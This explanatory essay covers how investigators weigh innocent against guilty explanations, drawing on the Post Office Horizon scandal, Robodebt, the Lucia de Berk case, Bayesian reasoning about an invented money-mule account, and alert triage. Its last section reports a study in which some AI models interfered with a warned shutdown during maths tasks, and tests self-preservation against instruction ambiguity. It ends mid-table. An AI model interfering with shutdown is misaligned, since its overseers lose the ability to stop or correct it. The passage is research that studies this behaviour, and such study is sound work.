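The British Post Office prosecuted people who ran or worked in its branches based on records it had not checked in this way. From 2000, branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch, had less cash than Horizon calculated, the difference was a shortfall.

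As the Court of Appeal explained in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Post Office treated a shortfall as proof that money was missing. It blamed dishonesty, or at best carelessness, and demanded repayment unless the sub-postmaster could prove otherwise. Horizon had no function for disputing its figures, and a branch could not start a new trading period until the sub-postmaster had declared its accounts complete.

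Faulty software could create the same shortfall by overstating what the branch should hold. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 entries. Among them, the judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found 25 bugs that could alter branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of these had a lasting effect. One entry, the Callendar Square bug, had effects from 2000 to 2010.

A shortfall is the difference between Horizon's figure and the cash counted in the branch, and its size doesn't show which number is wrong. Recounting the cash would have tested only the cash figure. To test Horizon's figure, the Post Office could have used Fujitsu's audit data, a complete record of every key staff pressed in a branch. An investigator could have followed each transaction to see whether Horizon's figure matched what staff had entered. Fraser could think of no sensible reason for not consulting this data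 in a dispute. The Post Office relied instead on management data, which he found confusing and contradictory.

The people who most needed the audit data could not get it themselves. The Post Office had a contractual right to Fujitsu's information, but when Seema Misra's defence asked for Horizon data in 2009, staff objected to the cost because the contract limited the number of requests each year. Fujitsu also kept logs of known bugs. As far as the Court of Appeal knew, the Post Office had disclosed none of these logs in any of the 42 prosecutions the court was reviewing.

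The transactions in a branch's accounts sometimes came from outside the branch. Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Inserted transactions looked like the sub-postmaster's own, so an investigator who had only the branch accounts could not have told them apart, as with the misfiled payments in the invented account.

Horizon's false figures also had real effects. Some sub-postmasters covered shortfalls with their own or borrowed money. Others could not pay and falsified their accounts to hide losses they did not accept as theirs. An investigator would then find a shortfall and false accounts, which together look like theft, although one software fault could have led to both. Such cases led to convictions, and in 2010 an internal Post Office report cited the record of prosecutions to support the view that sub-postmasters were guilty and Horizon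 was sound.

Looking at many branches together would have pointed to the software, because a few shared faults are a simpler explanation of hundreds of unexplained shortfalls than hundreds of separate thefts. This can't clear any particular branch, but it is a strong reason to examine the software before accusing anyone. By 2010, staff at both organisations had discussed a note recording that one bug was affecting about 40 branches, but they had not told any of those branches. One possible consequence listed in the note was that branches could blame Horizon for future discrepancies.

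The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions, as it recorded in a later judgment (2021). The other three appeals failed; the Post Office had argued that those prosecutions did not depend on Horizon data. About 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Thousands more people were held responsible for shortfalls without being convicted. The public inquiry's first report linked at least 13 suicides to the scandal and found that at least 59 more people had contemplated suicide, according to Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*.

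### Robodebt's average incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false anomalies through a calculation that worked as its designers intended. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. If the average was higher than the income someone had declared while claiming benefits, the difference looked like undeclared earnings.

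A hypothetical student earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then stops work, claims benefits and correctly declares no income. Averaging the annual income over 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight on benefits. The annual income and the declaration are both correct, but the fortnightly income is wrong because it was calculated from the annual total instead of measured.

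An expert who reported to the royal commission makes the same point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. Payslips or an employer's payroll records for the weeks on benefits would have shown what each person earned. Some recipients may have received too much, but averaging could not identify them.

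Here the pay records were missing, and the scheme raised debts without them. Recipients got letters about earnings that could be five or more years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. A missing reply is weak evidence of whether the debt was real, since people may stay silent because they have no payslips or because they have something to hide.

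*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued roughly 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, or about 2,000 dollars each, often through private debt collectors.

According to Community Legal Centres Australia, tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases while the Robodebt scheme was running, but those decisions did not stop the scheme. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

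## Weighing innocent against culpable explanations

An unexplained shortfall in a Post Office branch was consistent with either theft or a software fault. To find out which explanation the evidence favours, an investigator has to ask how probable that evidence would be under each one, including the innocent ones.

Suppose the analyst has not yet checked the invented account for a recording error. All four explanations are then still open: a knowing mule, a deceived mule, a lawful event and an error in the bank's data.

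### Explanations nobody has thought of

In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) advise courts and investigators on cases in which nurses or doctors may have killed patients. Several of their examples involve an innocent explanation that nobody considered at first. A nurse in Toronto came under suspicion after a cluster of deaths on a neonatal ward, but new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles were later found to be a possible cause. On an English neonatal ward, similar suspicions lasted until a medical statistician worked out when deaths began to rise, and a neonatologist recognised that date as the one when the supplier of milk formula changed.

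Other innocent explanations are more ordinary. In one hospital, most deaths happened in the morning, when most nurses are on duty. More patients there would die during a full-time nurse's shifts than outside them, even if the nurse harmed no one. A conscientious nurse who checks on patients often will also discover a death sooner, so it is recorded in that nurse's shift instead of the next.

Green and colleagues point out that accused nurses and their lawyers may not think of innocent explanations themselves. A bank customer is in a worse position because they usually don't know what the bank's system detected. The analyst therefore has to look for innocent explanations without waiting for the customer to offer one.

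The list of explanations for the invented account leaves out at least one possibility. The account holder may have sold a car honestly for 9,000 pounds and then sent 8,100 to a fraudster pretending to sell another, which would make the account holder a victim. The arithmetic is simpler with four explanations, so we can start with those and add the cheated buyer afterwards.

### Starting from the flagged accounts

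This account is one of the 10,790 that the invented bank's system flagged, so the analyst starts from the number of flagged accounts under each explanation. The analyst then learns that other fraud victims have reported the payee who received the 8,100 pounds. The bank's model does not use such reports.

Suppose that 30% of mules send money to a payee whom victims have already reported, because fraudsters use the same receiving account several times. The figure is the same for both kinds of mule, since the fraudster chooses the payee. For lawful events and recording errors, suppose it is one in a thousand. Multiplying each count by the matching probability gives the number of flagged accounts that we would expect to have a reported payee:

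| Explanation | Flagged accounts | Probability of a reported payee | Accounts with a reported payee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing mule | 400 | 0.30 | 120 | 48% |
| Deceived mule | 400 | 0.30 | 120 | 48% |
| Lawful event | 9,490 | 0.001 | 9.5 | 3.8% |
| Recording error | 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

This is Bayes' rule. For any explanation Hᵢ and new evidence E, it reads:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ)

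The denominator is the sum over all the explanations on the list, which comes to about 250 accounts when we work with counts. With only two explanations, the rule is easier to use as odds, where the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio of the payee report is 0.30 ÷ 0.001 = 300 for a deceived mule against a lawful event, and 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1 for a deceived mule against a knowing one.

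### Whether there was a crime, and whether the customer knew

The report about the payee makes it 96% probable that the account handled the proceeds of a crime, but it gives no evidence about whether the account holder knew. The bank has good reason to hold further payments and warn the bank that sent the 9,000 pounds. But if it accused every customer in this position of knowingly laundering money, it would be wrong slightly more than half the time.

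Green and colleagues note that in most murder cases someone has clearly committed a crime, and investigators have to find out who. When a nurse's patients die in unusual numbers, investigators also have to find out whether there was a crime at all. With a mule account, the bank knows from the start whose account moved the money and may soon be nearly certain there was a crime, but it still has to find out whether the account holder knew about it.

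Proof that the account holder made the payment does not show whether they knowingly took part in fraud. The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, reports that the industry group Mobey Forum distinguishes three kinds of customer caught up in fraud. Some are unaware of the payment because a thief has stolen their login details, some know about the payment but misunderstand what they are authorising, and some consent because a fraudster has manipulated them. A manipulated customer may pass every security check and truthfully tell the bank that they authorised the payment. A valid login is therefore evidence against theft of the login details, but it is about equally probable whether the account holder is a knowing mule or a deceived one.

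Suppose the account holder now shows the analyst messages from a fake employer offering a job as a "payments assistant" and explaining how to forward the money. In this invented case, the analyst would expect such messages from 40% of deceived mules, 5% of knowing ones, and almost no one else. Of the 120 knowing mules with a reported payee, 6 would have such messages, compared with 48 of the 120 deceived mules. The probability that the account holder is a knowing mule therefore falls from 48% to 6 ÷ (6 + 48), or 11%.

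That result depends heavily on the figure of 5%, which stands for knowing mules who went through a sham recruitment or made up the messages later. Changing it and leaving everything else alone gives:

| Knowing mules who could show such messages | Probability of a knowing mule |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 50% |

A bank would struggle to estimate this percentage from its own records if, like OCBC, it can give both kinds of mule the same label. The percentage could also change if recruiters learn that such messages protect their mules. They may then send a fake job offer to everyone, which would make the messages worthless as evidence. An analyst who isn't sure of the figure should work out the result for the lowest and highest plausible values, because the exact figure doesn't matter if both lead to the same decision.

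Suppose that 100 of the 9,490 customers whom the bank counted under lawful events were cheated buyers who had paid a fraudster for a car that did not exist, and that victims had reported the payee in 30% of those cases too. That adds 30 accounts with a reported payee. Before the messages turn up, the probability of a knowing mule is then 43% instead of 48%, and the probability of a cheated buyer is 11%. Leaving an explanation off the list gives it a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise.

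### Counting the same fact twice

The model flagged the account partly because the money left within a day, so the counts of flagged mules and other customers already reflect that fact. An analyst who treats it as further evidence counts it twice. Suppose 90% of mules and 20% of other customers forward most of a large sum that quickly. Multiplying the original counts by these figures would wrongly raise the share of mules among flagged accounts from 7.4% to 26%.

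Facts outside the score can overlap too. If three victims have reported the payee, the analyst can't multiply by 300 for each report to get a likelihood ratio of 27 million, because the three may have met in the same online group and copied one mistaken report. The correct probability for each new fact is conditional on both the explanation and the facts already counted. For the second report, the analyst needs to estimate how often a payee with one report gets another, both when the payee works with fraudsters and when the first report was a mistake.

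### The prosecutor's fallacy and Lucia de Berk

In the invented case, the probability that a lawful event involves a reported payee is 0.1%. The probability that an event involving a reported payee is lawful is 3.8%, which is 38 times as high. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional. Green and colleagues give the example that the probability that a dog has four legs is very different from the probability that a four-legged animal is a dog.

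In 2003 a court in The Hague sentenced Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders of patients. The following year an appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven. De Berk had been present at a surprising number of emergencies in which a patient needed resuscitation. At the Juliana Children's Hospital she worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts under study, and all eight emergencies happened during her shifts.

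Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), two of whom had testified for the defence, describe Henk Elffers's calculation for the prosecution in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*. Elffers assumed that incidents were independent and equally likely in every shift, whichever nurse was on duty. For each of three wards, he calculated the probability that chance alone would place at least as many incidents in de Berk's shifts as had occurred. He multiplied the result for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have had such a run. He then multiplied the results for the three wards together and arrived at a probability of less than one in 342 million.

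Even if this figure had been right, it would have been the probability of so many incidents occurring by chance, not the probability that chance explained the incidents. Elffers told the court that his result did not show de Berk was guilty. The court wrote that it was "extremely improbable" that she had experienced all the incidents coincidentally. Meester and colleagues consider this wording ambiguous, but they report that the appeal judges did commit the fallacy of confusing the two probabilities while the two defence experts were giving evidence.

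To get from one probability to the other, the court needed to know how common murderous nurses are. Green and colleagues put the odds that any particular practitioner is a murderer, before considering other evidence, at around one in millions. If the odds were one to five million, and the run of deaths was a million times more probable under murder than under chance, chance would still be five times more probable than murder as the explanation. There are so many nurses and doctors in the world that some will have an extraordinary run of deaths by chance. Similarly, a California couple once won two lotteries on the same day, at odds that one estimate put at one in 26 trillion, and nobody seriously concluded that the draws were rigged.

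### Recalculating the figure

The figure of one in 342 million was also wrong as an answer to Elffers's own question, because multiplying the probabilities for separate wards penalises anyone who has worked in several places. A nurse with an average record has a probability of about one half of matching that record on each ward, so after 20 wards the product would be below one in a million.

Elffers also used the incidents at the children's hospital twice, first as the reason to suspect de Berk and then as a test of that suspicion. Meester and colleagues analysed only the data from the Red Cross Hospital. This gave a probability of 0.0038 with its two wards combined and 0.022 with the wards treated separately. Both are above 0.001, the threshold Elffers had chosen for rejecting chance.

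Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, kept Elffers's data but allowed innocent nurses to differ. Some nurses call a doctor sooner than others, and some work more of the shifts in which emergencies are common. If incident rates vary between nurses according to an exponential distribution, the probability that a nurse experiences at least k incidents is

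P(at least k) = (m / (1 + m))ᵏ

where m is the average number for a nurse with as many shifts. De Berk worked 201 shifts, for which m is 3.13, and experienced 14 incidents. The formula gives 0.0206, or one in 49. The researchers call the assumed variation modest, but it means that, of any two nurses, one has at least twice the other's rate in two cases out of three. They had no measurements to show that real nurses differ this much. Their result does show how far the court's figure depended on the assumption that nurses do not differ at all.

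| Calculation | Probability of so many incidents by chance |
|---|---|
| Elffers: three wards, results multiplied | 1 in 342 million |
| Same data, wards combined | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Same data, wards combined, nurses allowed to differ | 1 in 49 |
| Red Cross Hospital only, wards combined | 1 in 263 |
| Red Cross Hospital only, wards separate | 1 in 45 |

Changing the data matters as much as changing the formula. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) repeats Elffers's multiplication on data that the philosopher Ton Derksen had corrected, and gets one in 688. But Derksen had also removed incidents for a legal reason that, according to Gill and colleagues, makes no statistical sense.

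No formula could correct for how the hospitals had collected the data. Gill and colleagues report that investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relabelled others without a clear reason. Much of the information came from the memories of staff who knew what the investigators were looking for. A bank could make the same mistake by comparing a review of a suspected customer's payments over a year with a quick search of everyone else's.

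Critics also tried to calculate the probability of guilt itself. The econometrician Aart de Vos started from odds of 1 to 100,000 that a nurse was a murderer. He multiplied them by 7,000 for the 14 incidents, by 50 for toxic substances in the blood of two patients, by 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a compulsion, and by one half because de Berk never confessed. This gave odds of 8.75 to 1, or about a 90% probability of guilt. Meester and colleagues object that these numbers can hardly be justified. Their own likelihood ratio for the incidents, using only the Red Cross Hospital, was 91 on assumptions that a prosecutor might prefer and about 25 on assumptions that suit the defence. Replacing de Vos's 7,000 with 91 lowers the probability of guilt to 10%, and replacing it with 25 lowers it to 3%.

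After new medical evidence came to light, a court retried the case and acquitted de Berk in 2010. De Vos had put the probability of her guilt at 90%, but his method still had an advantage over a single figure of one in 342 million, because anyone could see which assumption to challenge.

Statistics of this kind can still be a good reason to investigate. Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted of 15 murders in 2000, also had an unusual number of deaths among his patients. A first police inquiry found too little evidence to charge him. The police then learned that someone had altered patients' wills in his favour, and found that he had falsified medical records to make healthy patients look ill. Such evidence would be very surprising if the deaths were natural. Green and colleagues add that if a careful, open-minded search finds no such evidence, that may itself be strong evidence of innocence.

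### Methods for comparing explanations

Forensic scientists have a procedure for setting up such comparisons before they see the test results. Roger Cook, Ian Evett and colleagues at Britain's Forensic Science Service published it in 1998 as a model for case assessment. The scientist first writes down at least two competing accounts, usually one from the prosecution and one from the defence. Before running a test, the scientist estimates how probable each possible result would be under each account, and chooses tests whose results are likely to differ between them. Making the estimates first makes it harder to decide afterwards that the prosecution's account had predicted the result all along.

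The same researchers distinguished the levels at which explanations can compete. Suppose a burglary suspect has glass on his jumper. The scientist can ask whether the glass came from the broken window, whether the suspect broke the window, or whether he committed the burglary. Strong evidence that the glass came from the window may be weak evidence that he committed the burglary, because he might have been walking past when someone else broke it. For the invented account, the report about the payee has a likelihood ratio of 300 on whether the money was stolen and 1 on whether the account holder knew.

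Intelligence agencies teach a method that does without probabilities, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. As Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, describe it, the analyst goes through these steps:

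1. List all the hypotheses and all the relevant evidence.
2. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence.
3. Mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove or move down the evidence that does little to separate the hypotheses.
5. Count only the inconsistent evidence, and prefer the hypothesis that has least of it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on particular assumptions, and name future observations that would support or contradict it.

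The table forces the analyst to consider innocent explanations, but counting inconsistencies loses much of the information in the evidence. A large inflow and a quick outflow are consistent with all four explanations of the invented account, so the method would produce a four-way tie even though 88% of such accounts have a lawful explanation at that point. After the payee report and the messages, the knowing mule and the deceived mule would still be tied if the analyst marked the messages as consistent with both. If the analyst marked them as inconsistent with a knowing mule, the deceived mule would rank first, but in neither case could the table express a probability of 11%.

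Dhami and colleagues tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom had just had a half-day of training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the man was most likely to be from the Conda, at 46%. The Dengo came second, at 31%, although they were the largest tribe.

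| | Trained in the method | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Considered how well each clue separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Training improved some habits but did not make the answers noticeably more accurate. Trained analysts were much more likely to ignore base rates, which the method gives no guidance on, and more than a third of them reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

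Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only the inconsistent evidence, so the experiment tested the method as people use it rather than as Heuer designed it. The analysts had an average of just 14 months' experience in the job. Because the task gave them the complete list of hypotheses, it could not show whether the method helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed, which may be the method's main value in a case like the Toronto ward. Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as an alternative, although they expect that analysts would need software to help them.

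### Whether statistics alone can justify blame

The calculation for the invented account started from each group's share of flagged accounts. Suppose such shares had given a 95% probability that the customer was a knowing mule, without any evidence about this customer. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that would be enough to hold someone responsible.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the best-known example in 1977. A rodeo sells only 499 tickets but has 1,000 spectators, and nobody records who paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. It is 50.1% probable that he did not pay, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim is more probable than not. If that were enough, the organisers could win against every spectator in turn, including the 499 who bought tickets, which most people find unacceptable.

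A higher probability does not remove the discomfort. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines two men who independently shoot at a third. One fires 95 pellets and the other five. A single pellet kills the victim, and nobody can tell who fired it, so the probability that it was the first man is 95%. In a survey Thomson cites, over two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at a probability of 95% or less, yet she expects readers to be uneasy about convicting the first man of murder.

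Thomson suggests that people find such cases lacking in evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. In another of her examples, a taxi causes an accident at night, and 60% of the taxis in town belong to a company whose cabs are all red. That percentage neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain what the witness saw. If the red-cab company had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain the accident. The testimony and the party would both count as individualised evidence.

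Statistics can also have a causal connection to the fact in question. If an employer's workforce has a very different racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection of a particular applicant. For the invented account, the 3.7% share of knowing mules among flagged accounts has no causal connection to what this customer knew, but the messages from the fake employer do. If the customer really was deceived, that would explain why the messages exist.

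Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference by whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Someone with one lottery ticket in a million can be almost sure of having lost, but would be just as sure if the ticket had won. Someone who has checked the numbers in a newspaper would probably have read something different if the ticket had won. The probability of error can be the same in both cases, yet we normally say that only the second person knows the ticket lost.

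An analyst who blames a customer because 95% of such customers are guilty has a belief that is insensitive to whether that customer is guilty, since the percentage would be the same if the customer were one of the innocent 5%. By contrast, a message in which the customer haggles over the fee for moving stolen money would probably not exist if the customer had been deceived.

Enoch and colleagues defend the law's suspicion of statistical evidence by its effects on people's incentives, and do not think that courts should value knowledge for its own sake. If a court would hold every spectator at the rodeo liable, a ticket does not protect its buyer from being sued, so the threat of liability gives nobody a reason to buy one. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, the three say that their earlier paper offered only the beginning of an epistemological explanation. *Statistical Evidence*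 (2022) likewise holds that epistemic worries unrelated to accuracy do not neatly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility.

Defenders of probabilistic proof reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Enoch and colleagues illustrate the problem with a witness who is right about 70% of the buses she identifies as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. A court may accept her word, but it would normally refuse to rely on the fact that the company owns 70% of local buses. Relying on either kind of evidence would lead to a wrong finding in 30 cases out of 100. Ferdinand Schoeman, whom they cite, is sympathetic to the view that the distinction has no sound basis, and he attributes the intuition behind it to cognitive biases.

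Ignoring group statistics can also produce mistakes. Suppose a witness tells blue buses from others correctly 70% of the time, but only 10% of the buses in the area are blue. When she says a bus was blue, she has only a 21% chance of being right, because she will mistake many of the other buses for blue ones. Thomson accepts that eyewitnesses may be less reliable than statistics. She thinks individualised evidence is valuable for some reason other than raising the probability, though she calls it a very hard question why having such evidence makes us more willing to impose liability.

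The defenders are right about decisions whose purpose is to limit harm. Enoch and colleagues themselves accept that a deli's poor record is a good reason to avoid its sandwiches, and a 96% probability that money is stolen is likewise a good reason to hold a payment for a day. The case for requiring something more is stronger when a bank accuses a customer. If it accused 1,000 customers because 95% of their group were guilty, about 50 of them would be innocent, and no change in their own conduct could have kept them off the list. With equally accurate evidence about each customer's conduct, the bank might still accuse 50 innocent people, but customers could have reduced their risk by behaving honestly.

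## Gathering the context that separates the explanations

Evidence about a customer's own conduct takes time to collect, and some of it is private, so an analyst with a queue of alerts can't look up everything about every account. A sensible rule is to collect the fact whose probability differs most between the remaining explanations, provided that this doesn't take too long or intrude too much on the customer's privacy.

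### Choosing the next check

Suppose the analyst of the invented account has narrowed the explanations down to a knowing mule and a deceived one, and thinks them equally probable. A check will turn something up with probability p if the first explanation is true and q if the second is. An analyst who then picks the more probable explanation will be right with probability

½ + ½ × |p − q|

The value of the check therefore depends on the difference between p and q, and a large likelihood ratio is not enough. Suppose that 2% of knowing mules and 0.02% of deceived ones have an earlier conviction for money laundering. A conviction has a likelihood ratio of 100, but the analyst will almost never find one, so the check raises the chance of being right only from 50% to 51%. In the earlier example, 40% of deceived mules and 5% of knowing ones could show messages from a fake employer. Those messages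 have a likelihood ratio of only 8, but asking for them raises the chance of being right to 67.5%.

When one explanation is already much more probable than the others, it may remain the most probable whatever the result of a check. The check can still be worthwhile if its result could change the decision. For example, a fact that raises the probability of a knowing mule from 3.7% to 24% might justify holding a payment but would not justify an accusation.

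At the invented bank, 88% of flagged accounts have a lawful explanation, so most of the checking would burden people who have done nothing wrong. Spending half an hour on the telephone with each of the 10,790 customers would take about 5,400 hours. If the bank first looked up which payees victims had reported, it would have only about 250 customers to call, which would take 125 hours. However, 560 of the 800 flagged mules sent their money to a payee nobody had reported, so the bank would need some other way to check them.

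Eight kinds of context are often worth considering:

| Kind of context | Question about the invented account | Explanations it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| The subject's own history | Has the account received and spent lump sums before? | Lawful event from both kinds of mule |
| A suitable peer group | How quickly do other customers spend a windfall of this size? | Lawful event from both kinds of mule |
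| Role and authorisation | Does the account holder trade in cars, or collect money for a club? Who approved the payment? | Lawful event from mules, and a stolen login from both |
| Order of events | Did the job offer arrive before the money, or only after the bank asked questions? | Deceived mule from knowing mule |
| Linked parties | Who sent the 9,000 pounds, and who else has paid the payee? | Lawful event from both kinds of mule |
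| Origin of the data | Does the sending bank's record show the same payment? | Recording error from the other three |
| Changes in the system or policy | Did the bank change its software or its alert rules that week? | Recording error or faulty alert from anything the customer did |
| The subject's own account | How does the account holder explain the money, and what supports the explanation? | Potentially all four |

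The useful peer group here is other customers who received a windfall, not other shop workers.

Customers can tell a bank things that payment records don't contain. The Paypers describes how the company Refine Intelligence has banks telephone customers in high-risk cases, which its co-founder Uri Rivner calls "calling the key witness to testify." The caller listens for signs that the customer is repeating a script, is under pressure, or has been told to keep the conversation secret. The article gives no figures on how well this works. A money mule who is knowingly involved can prepare a story, so the most useful answers are ones the bank can check, such as the name of a car's buyer. Once a bank has reported a customer to the authorities, laws against tipping off suspects may limit what it can say to that customer.

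### What security analysts need to know

Security analysts make this kind of choice many times a day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for attacks. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that they need to track the network's state to judge whether an alert is accurate, and nobody disagreed.

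The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms at his centre were false positives but that staff still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most such alarms to benign triggers, which are legitimate events that correctly match a rule. They base this on impressions from interviews, whereas Yang and colleagues counted alerts and put the share at about half.

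In the interviews, analysts often settled an alarm by learning an ordinary fact about the organisation. Analysts at one centre investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company until they discovered that the customer had recently bought that company. Another team misread a network's silence on Fridays because they hadn't allowed for the customer's working week. A furniture seller set off an alarm about database attacks whenever it sold a drop table, because "drop table" is also a database command. At another centre, a large amount of unfamiliar traffic came from a newly installed security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the tool, even though the networking team sat next to them.

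A better detector might still have lacked this context, and analysts can't always get it either. Companies that outsource their monitoring decide how much to share, and some government clients classify the network diagrams an analyst would need. Analysts at outside firms also described pressure to pass doubtful alarms to the client, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent, which leaves the client to find the context. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, mostly at European centres in the security sector, and did not measure how much any piece of context improved decisions.

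In a newer field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from that centre. They asked the employees whether each alarm pointed to a true security problem, and why. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their decisions correctly.

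The analysts may have drawn on knowledge of their network that they found hard to put into words. They may also have relied on base rates. If 83% of the alarms in such a test were false, someone who called every alarm false would score just as well. An analyst who relies on base rates will miss the real attacks, so a record of correct decisions does not show that the analyst gathered the right facts.

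### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score helps staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with the child-welfare system, so workers saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers followed the incorrect scores less often than the correct ones.

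*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this to the workers' freedom to consult the correct history in the county's data systems. In the table's terms, they had access to the origin of the data. But they could have disagreed with a score without noticing the fault, because the details of the report in front of them might have made a family look much safer or much less safe than the score did. Either way, a worker who could see only the score could not have corrected it.

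People may not use the facts available to them. Someone with automation bias trusts a system too much and may act on its recommendation despite information that contradicts it. In *Improving human-AI partnerships in child welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), screeners in Allegheny County said in interviews that they used knowledge the model lacked. Such interviews show how workers think they decide, but not whether the extra knowledge improved their decisions.

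Working conditions also affect how much context a worker can gather. Access to a family's file does little to inform a worker who has no time to read it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that most research on people deciding with AI consists of isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms, whereas real agencies work under organisational pressure, with little time and limited resources.

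### When context misleads

Giving analysts more context also creates more opportunity for prejudice and confirmation bias. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested this on five fingerprint examiners. Each examiner received a pair of prints that he had declared a match years earlier, and was falsely told that the pair came from a notorious misidentification. Only one still found a match, three said the prints came from different people, and one could not decide. The sample is very small, but the prints had not changed, and the story about them had no bearing on whether they matched. Context could have similarly biased the hospital staff who recalled incidents for the Lucia de Berk investigation.

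Leaving out context also has dangers. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions in Allegheny County. If staff had simply followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward would have been 20%. Workers' actual decisions reduced it to 9%, and in interviews they described weighing the whole situation and allowing for the algorithm's limits. The smaller gap does not prove that their decisions were more accurate. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020) describes a study of affected communities which found that the algorithms' lack of contextual understanding was one reason people distrusted them.

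The rule for choosing what to collect keeps out some prejudicial facts, because the analyst has to say in advance which explanations a fact would separate. A foreign-sounding surname doesn't separate the explanations for the invented account, since it could point to a victim of exploitation as much as to an offender. But a prejudiced analyst could make up probabilities to fit the suspicion, so the bank also needs other safeguards. Analysts can judge the payments before they learn the customer's name, and write down what each possible answer to a question would mean before they ask it.

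### Rerunning a case with an AI system

Researchers can place an AI model in the same situation a thousand times, change a sentence of its instructions, and count how often its behaviour changes. This intervention replaces guesses about probabilities with measured frequencies. A bank can't do the same with a customer, because it can't send them through the same week again with one thing changed.

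Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) used this approach at Google DeepMind in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had given models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown. One explanation was that the models valued their own survival. Another was that their instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority.

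The researchers began with the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out before it acts. When the model had advance notice of a possible shutdown and still failed to comply, this text always mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. They then varied the situation, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Situation | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
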